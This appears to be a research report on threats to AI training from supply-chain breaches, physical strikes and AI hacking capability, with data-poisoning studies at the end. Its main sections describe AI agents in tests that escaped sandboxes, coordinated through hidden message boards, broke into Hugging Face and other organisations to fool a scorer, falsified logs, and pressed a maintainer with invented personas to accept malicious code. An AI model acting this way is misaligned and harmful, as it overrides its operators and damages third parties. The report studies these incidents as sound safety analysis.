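Attackers have also taken AI developers' data from companies that the developers rely on. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to measure traffic on its website for programmers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that nobody had breached its own systems and that the intruder hadn't obtained chats, passwords or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel.

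The second case came closer to training because it involved Mercor, a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. In March 2026 Mercor told the news site TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by a compromise of LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI models from different companies. Attackers had put malicious code into published versions of the program. Wired reported soon afterwards that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and that OpenAI was checking whether any of its training data had been exposed.

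Both were thefts, and neither company reported that anyone had altered data on its way to a model. But the Mercor case shows how a theft can still slow training. A developer that learns of a breach at a contractor has to find out what the intruders saw and whether they changed anything, and it may stop taking the contractor's data until it knows. Meta chose to pause, so the attackers interrupted part of its data supply without breaking into Meta's own computers. There is no public estimate of how long the interruption lasted or whether it delayed any model's release.

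### Buildings: the drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

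The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. In the Emirates, the authorities cut the electricity to a group of data centres because of a fire. Cloud companies divide each region into several zones so that if one fails, the others keep running. The Emirates region had three zones, and the strikes knocked out two of them on the same day. Banks, payment companies, ride-hailing apps and food-delivery services had outages.

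Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew. It first expected repairs to take at least a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. About a day later, it warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran then struck the sites again. By the time of a later truce, Amazon expected to need months to restore the region to full operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

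No public report shows that the strikes interrupted any AI training. The closest known connection to a frontier developer involves the use of a finished model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but the military didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Amazon's private customers don't have to disclose disruptions either, so one of them may have lost a small training run without reporting it. A frontier-sized run would have been much harder to hide because it needs so many chips in one place.

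Even so, the strikes are the best public evidence of what physical sabotage could do to a data centre used for training. The outage was far longer than a developer would expect from a software fault. A developer hit in the same way could restart from its checkpoints only if it found tens of thousands of spare chips at another site. Iran attacked openly because it was already at war and had no need to hide. A government at peace would usually need to hide its role, and a company could hardly consider a drone strike.

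### Rival companies

No public case shows one AI company sabotaging another's training. The closest is the ByteDance case, in which the accused was an insider and any rivalry was between two teams. People known to have harmed an AI company to benefit a competing business have usually done so by theft. For instance, Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking hundreds of confidential documents about AI chips to build a start-up in China.

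How much we can infer from the lack of known cases depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Suppose companies had secretly sabotaged their rivals' training ten times. If each attack had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would still be secret is about one in a thousand. If each had only a 10 per cent chance, it is about 35 per cent. The 50 and 10 per cent figures are invented, but 50 per cent is plausible for crude attacks that stop a run for weeks, because hundreds of employees would notice and some would talk. For quiet tampering, 10 per cent may be more realistic. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that AI companies haven't been wrecking one another's runs, but poor evidence that none has ever tried something subtler.

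The ByteDance case suggests that tampering can stay hidden for a long time. If the former colleagues are right, capable engineers spent months looking for the cause of faults in their own system while the man responsible sat in their meetings. After they found it, the company said nothing publicly for more than two months. A developer that discovered a competitor's tampering would have similar reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would alarm its investors and customers and reveal its weaknesses to other attackers. It would also have a reason to speak up, because it could sue and embarrass the competitor, but it would need to prove who was responsible. ByteDance managed this only because the suspect had logged in under his own name.

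## What hacking competitions and cyber tests show about AI attackers

Tian Keyu could interfere with ByteDance's training because he already worked there. An outsider would have to break in first, and AI models have become much better at breaking into computers since 2025. Governments, universities and developers measure this skill in controlled tests. The newest results leave little doubt that the best models can take over a fairly secure simulated company network without human help. These results are much weaker evidence that a model could spoil a rival's training run.

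### What the tests measure

In a capture-the-flag contest, players score by finding a short piece of text, the flag, that the organisers have hidden in a program or a small simulated system. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as code-breaking or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well in a comparison soon afterwards, averaging 71.4 per cent to Mythos Preview's 68.6 per cent.

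Other tests use flaws in real software. A model may have to find a flaw, reproduce a known one, or repair one. In harder tests, it has to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner hasn't allowed. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control takes extra skill. *ExploitGym* (2026), which introduced a large set of these exploit tests, therefore treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as different capabilities. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, and the attacker has to move from one to the next until it reaches a goal.

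Models outgrow these tests quickly. Anthropic began in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges and has added harder tests as its models improved. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months but later shortened this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

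Scores can also mislead because models cheat. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that gets a flag this way may lack the skill that the puzzle was meant to test. But a real attacker has no rules to follow, so the ability to find shortcuts still has some relevance.

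### DARPA's two challenges

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven automated systems looked for flaws in one another's programs, exploited them and repaired their own, with no human help. The organisers had written the software for the contest, and it was much simpler than commercial software. The winner, Mayhem, then played against leading human teams at the hacking conference DEF CON and finished last.

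DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software. Teams had to build systems that used language models to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the seven teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. The organisers had planted flaws in open-source programs, whose code is public.

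DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides that announced the results in August 2025, lists 70 planted flaws. Together, the teams found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's website gives higher shares, 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, up from 37 and 25 per cent at the semifinal a year earlier. The website's shares are higher because they are based on a smaller total. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that backed the contest, gives a total of 63 challenges, which makes 54 found 86 per cent and 43 patched 68 per cent.

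DARPA's best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be proving that a flaw existed, patching it, assessing a report of a flaw, or some combination. The teams spent a total of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, the full amount would have paid for about 2,360 successes, which seems too many for seven teams working on 70 planted flaws. The $82,000 would have paid for about 540, so the $152 may leave out most of the spending on other computing. Dividing the total spending by the 72 different flaws the teams found, planted and real, gives a more cautious figure of about $5,000 per flaw. That is still cheap, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single serious flaw.

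The contest rewarded defence, but finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack. However, the organisers gave the competing systems the source code, which someone attacking a rival's private training software usually wouldn't have.

### Building working exploits

CyberGym, one of the main tests of work on known flaws, measures how well a model can reproduce them. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on all 1,507 tasks in April 2026, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51 per cent, according to Tech Jack Solutions. By September Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because its models were scoring too close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that several older tests had the same problem. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on those tests, although Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

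Developers publish results like these in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of the same model. Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which is for approved organisations. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one test, ExploitBench, from 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It awards points for how far an attack gets, from reaching the flawed code to taking complete control of the program. Mythos 5.1 had ten attempts at each flaw. In half of the attempts, the testing software prompted it to continue if it gave up early, but this raised its average score only from 11.8 to 12.6 points out of 16. It gained complete control in 222 of the 410 attempts, or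 54 per cent.

Mythos 5.1 did better on a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It built a complete exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when an attacker takes control of one part of the browser.

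Scores are far lower without such help. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 received up-to-date versions of 228 open-source projects, with about 830 starting points and no hints about where the flaws were. It reached the top score on 17 targets, or about 2 per cent of the starting points, compared with 13 targets for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. All three models found at least a minor flaw in about four-fifths of their attempts, so Mythos 5.1, the newest, was better at exploiting flaws but no better at finding them.

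ExploitGym covers the widest range of software. It contains 898 real flaws in everyday applications, a browser component and the Linux operating system; Anthropic's version has 869. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must break out of the limits set for it and read a secret. In early results, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5. However, Anthropic used the model under test to judge whether each exploit relied on the intended flaw, and an independent judge would be more convincing. One ExploitGym run in 2026 led to a real break-in at another organisation.

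Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but said it was getting closer to the upper one. A model in the lower tier gives useful technical help but still depends on people for large operations, while one in the upper tier can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and that it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

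At least two developers seem to have had models with this skill. In OpenAI's own comparison on ExploitBench, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 per cent, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 74.2 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. If either company could have used its model against the other, the other could probably have done the same.

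### Crossing a whole network

AISI's first two cyber ranges were The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then reported that a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten.

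These networks were small and poorly defended. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber tests in the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model succeeded against weakly defended networks but failed against a properly configured and patched sandbox. In spring 2026 it was still reasonable to think that ordinary good security would keep these models out.

That has been harder to believe since 1 December 2026, when AISI published results from a tougher range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, when building its harder ranges. It tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. An attempt counted as a success if the model compromised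 the network without human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault in the test equipment stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

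GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate on the network were 78 per cent, it would do that only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they don't show what share of other networks it could break into. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

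This result is more important than the earlier ones because the models in Zero Energy found routes through the network that AISI hadn't put there intentionally. When testers plant a route, they guarantee that one exists, and the model only has to find it. Zero Energy is closer to what an attacker faces at a real company. In response, the NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

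### From a simulated network to a training cluster

A common reply to these results is that the public can't use the models in this form, which is partly true. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a risky cyber request, an older model usually answers it instead. Testers at Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to test these safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

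The safeguards matter much less if the attacker is the developer. A developer could switch off its own model's safeguards to attack a competitor, and it might also have a stronger unreleased model. A government might be able to compel or persuade a developer to help. The scores with safeguards off are the relevant ones for these attackers.

Other attackers may not have to wait long for similar capabilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed as well in cyber tests as the best closed models had four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. AISI warns that the shorter lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

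Even for an unrestricted model, a real developer would be harder to attack than AISI's earlier ranges, because those had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 60 per cent of its attempts on The Last Ones. At that rate, a model has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. If half of its failures alert defenders who then shut it out for good, its chance of ever succeeding is 75 per cent, even with no other limit on attempts. For a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, the chance is about 46 per cent. The one-half figure is invented, and the calculation ignores defenders who stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so it would lose little under this rule. For that model, the more important unknown is whether defenders would notice it before it finished.

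An intruder that can cross a network in about five hours leaves a security team little time to react, which favours a quick, destructive attack. Corrupting a training run unnoticed, however, may require staying hidden for days or weeks, which gives the developer more chances to find the intruder. None of the scores above measures how well a model can avoid detection for that long.

A training cluster also differs from the networks in these tests. AISI's ranges imitate company offices and industrial equipment, not a developer's private training software. AI models read code quickly, so they may well be good at working out how such software operates once they get in, but the published tests don't measure this ability.

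None of these tests includes a training run. They end when the model has read a secret or taken over a network, so they are evidence about whether it can gain access, not about the harm it could do afterward. They also don't show whether a model would attack without being told to, although AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

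In other ways, the tests probably understate the danger. In several of them, AISI limited how much text a model could process per attempt, and it found that without the limit, success rates would be too high to estimate task length reliably. In the Zero Energy test, the model worked alone. A company or intelligence service could spend far more than $50 and have its own experts help when the model got stuck.

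### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders have also used these models to find many real flaws. After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to look for flaws in important open-source software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and says it found and fixed several real problems. Anthropic also sells a tool that uses Mythos to scan customers' code.

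Mozilla has used successive Claude models to make Firefox more secure. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, as saying that each round "has left fewer, subtler bugs to find". Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found. So Firefox is getting safer, but a model released two months after another may find flaws that the earlier one missed. A developer therefore can't scan its systems once and consider them secure.

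A defender has some lasting advantages. It owns the source code, can search it before anyone else sees it, and can repeat the search without worrying about setting off alarms. But it has to close every serious route into its systems, while an attacker needs only one. It also has to fix the flaws it finds, and in DARPA's final, the teams failed to patch 11 of the 54 planted flaws they found. Some repairs require restarting machines, which a developer in the middle of an expensive training run may want to put off.

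Much therefore depends on who has the better model. The Decoder reports that AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as a chance for defenders to prepare. Leading developers are especially well placed to do so because they can use their newest models on their own systems before anyone else has them. The company with the strongest reason to slow a competitor is often the one that has fallen behind, and it would probably attack with a weaker model than its target could use for defence. But the advantage may last only a few months, and it helps only a developer that uses that time to find and fix its own flaws.

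## AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets that developers share. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, running programs as it goes. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week after the attack ended. Anthropic and AISI then found that models in their own tests had also attacked real organisations.

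### Warning signs inside OpenAI

The incident began in ordinary training, before any hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on files it couldn't reach because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online by attacking an internal service that supplies software to research jobs. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note on the same service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board.

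By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service. A security alert followed the next day, but the on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

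On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. Responders discovered the takeover the next day and rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The incident response managers still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. More than six weeks passed between the team's sighting in May and the break-in at Hugging Face.

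OpenAI's training had also accidentally encouraged this behaviour. When the company reviewed old training runs, it found cases where a model had broken out of its limits to finish a task and been rewarded for finishing. In one run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the model probed its limits more often as training went on.

### The break-in and its discovery

On 8 July the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access in several of the company's computing clusters. In total they ran code on 41 machines that process datasets.

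Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. It later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, spread over four and a half days, according to a technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but thousands of failures did not stop the agents because they tried so many routes so quickly.

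Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had determined that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted a separate investigation. The two companies compared findings on 20 July, and OpenAI recognised that its own models were probably behind both the intrusion and the unusual activity. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

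OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

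The attack weakened before Hugging Face ended it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. The damage might have been worse if those agents had kept running.

### The agents' aim

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task by 9 July, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

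Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

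This account of the agents' reasoning may be unreliable, because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they can't rule out that it lied. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained small tests of this. But Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion about the agents' aim from its own evidence, before the outside investigators had started work. None of the three accounts mentions any wish to damage Hugging Face.

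### What the agents reached and what they damaged

According to OpenAI, the agents obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also read parts of private datasets and copied a private 731-megabyte file of material for the CyberGym test. These were breaches of confidentiality in the sense used earlier.

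There is much less evidence of harm to integrity or availability. Three days after the attack, while still assessing the effect on customers, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and that it had checked its published software and found it clean. Fortune later reported that whenever the agents issued a destructive cloud command, they requested only a simulation. They did alter one private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never reached a working product.

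The company still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside specialists. Neither company has published the cost.

An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have been more dangerous, because developers around the world download models and training data from Hugging Face, and tampering there could spread into other companies' training. The agents never tried to alter a popular dataset, so their access doesn't show that they could have done it without anyone noticing.

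The agents did more damage inside OpenAI, though it was still limited. The outage on 4 July was a side effect of heavy use. The closest thing to deliberate corruption began on 9 July, when an agent substituted its own file for a trusted one used in hacking tests. It did this so that its test target would load the file, which would have made its task easy. Other jobs that requested the trusted file could have received the false one, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

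On 19 July agents went further and gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research cloud. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reported. The affected environment provided isolated workspaces for training jobs as well as tests, so this is the closest any of the agents is known to have come to a frontier developer's training. OpenAI reported no damage to a training run. The agents had a large advantage over an outside attacker because OpenAI had started them inside its own systems.

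### OpenAI's pauses in training

The incident slowed OpenAI's work mainly through the company's own response. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training of the main research model and of models derived from it. OpenAI had never meant to release that model, so stopping the training didn't directly delay a product, but it ended an experiment that had already used computing time and staff effort.

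In early August OpenAI paused some testing of Astra, its next major model, because internal assessments had shown large advances in programming and hacking. On 18 August it said it would pause some training of its newest models. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", the company wrote, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). By late August it was also delaying Astra's release. OpenAI hasn't said how much time it lost, but it had released both Astra and a successor by December, so the delay lasted a few months at most.

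The break-in doesn't explain all of this. Astra's new hacking skill would have worried OpenAI anyway, and the company presented the August slowdown as a way to keep its safety standards ahead of its models. Still, these are the clearest public examples of a frontier developer stopping training because of a security incident, and training stopped without anyone damaging a chip or a checkpoint.

The Mercor theft led Meta to stop work with a supplier, but OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that a saboteur could make a rival stop training by breaking into its systems. OpenAI stopped because its own models had misbehaved and it no longer trusted them. A company attacked by an outsider would not have that doubt unless it suspected that the intruder had altered its models. It might fix the vulnerability and carry on training within days.

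### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day, and reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

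The cause was partly human error. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other and left the models connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of their test environment. At least at first, they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

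In the most serious case, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model's written reasoning eventually included the conclusion that the system was real, but the model continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

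In the third break-in, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautiously says this fits a pattern of newer models behaving better. The evidence for that is very thin, because there is only one case per model and the exercise was different each time.

The first search missed a fourth case. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found more transcripts of runs with internet access and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's machine in January. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and then tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it going. It gained administrator access to the outside machine, changed its settings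 and read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate is probably a poor guide to how often a model would break in elsewhere. The search relied on AI agents and had already overlooked some transcripts, and most of the runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond its exercise.

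By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them develops AI. The attacks mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which a frontier developer would be more likely to withstand or at least notice.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5's reckless behaviour, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. There is less evidence that the incidents interrupted training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions a temporary halt, but the sentence mentioning it is from an AI-generated summary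 and gives no dates.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI had its own incident before Anthropic published anything. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. This time AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and stopped every run within an hour.

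AISI's *Incident Report* found that in ten of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. It counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort.

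In that effort, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AI developers depend on open-source software, as the LiteLLM compromise showed, so an agent that tries this unprompted could get into a developer's systems without targeting that developer. In this case, a careful volunteer stopped it. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

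As at OpenAI, difficult tasks seem to have contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to think no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed, so fixing the tests wouldn't completely solve the problem. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

### Would such agents sabotage a rival?

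The Hugging Face case shows that AI agents can get deep into a real AI company's internal systems without a person directing them, a question the simulated networks left open. OpenAI's staff chose the test and removed some of the safeguards, but the agents picked the target and organised the attack themselves. A developer or government that directed similar agents could probably do at least as well.

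The case provides much less evidence about whether an AI system would choose to harm its developer's competitors. It's debatable whether Hugging Face is a rival to OpenAI. It has trained small models, but its main business is hosting other people's, and OpenAI is a customer and publishes datasets there. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from damage to it. The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it held useful clues, and nothing in the published reasoning suggests that they were trying to help OpenAI compete.

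An agent with that kind of aim is more likely to steal than to sabotage, since it can't copy files from a machine it has wrecked. It could still do damage by accident, as the agents did when they overloaded OpenAI's software service. It might also attack a direct competitor that had something it needed for its task. Any delay to the competitor's training run would then be a side effect, but the competitor would have trouble telling it from deliberate sabotage.

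We can also conclude less from OpenAI's tests because the agents ran without the filters and standing instructions that come with its products. OpenAI later found that models taking the same test attacked its infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions of a released product. OpenAI ran that experiment itself and has an interest in the result, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a customer's agent is much less likely to make such attacks. This should not reassure a rival developer much, because a company can run its own model without those safeguards.

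Hugging Face was also more exposed than a training cluster, because its public service has to open files from strangers, and the agents got in through the part that opens them. In these cases, no agent that started outside a frontier developer reached the machines that train the developer's models.

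## Experiments on corrupted training data and faulty computation

A saboteur may be able to affect a rival's training without breaking into its systems, by publishing text that the rival later collects from the internet. Researchers have shown that a few hundred planted documents can put a backdoor into a small model. They haven't shown that so few documents can make a model less capable, which is usually what someone trying to hold back a rival would want.

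### Backdoors and general ability

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) separates data poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance from poisoning that plants a backdoor. A backdoor leaves the model's accuracy intact unless a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. Planting one also seems to take far less data, probably because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned documents. By contrast, a model learns grammar or arithmetic from millions of documents, and a few hundred poisoned ones are a tiny share of them.

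A backdoor also does little to hold a rival back, since the rival still finishes training a capable model on time. That could change if the rival discovers the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that undoing the damage may require retraining the model from scratch.

### From web-scale datasets to 250 documents

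In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular public datasets and found that an outsider could insert chosen material into them. Corrupting 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would have cost about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Carlini's team knew of no real attack of this kind, and supplied a fix for the most popular dataset downloader so that users could check whether files had changed.

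A model may not learn the behaviour an attacker intends, even if the attacker gets material into its training data. Researchers studying this question used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

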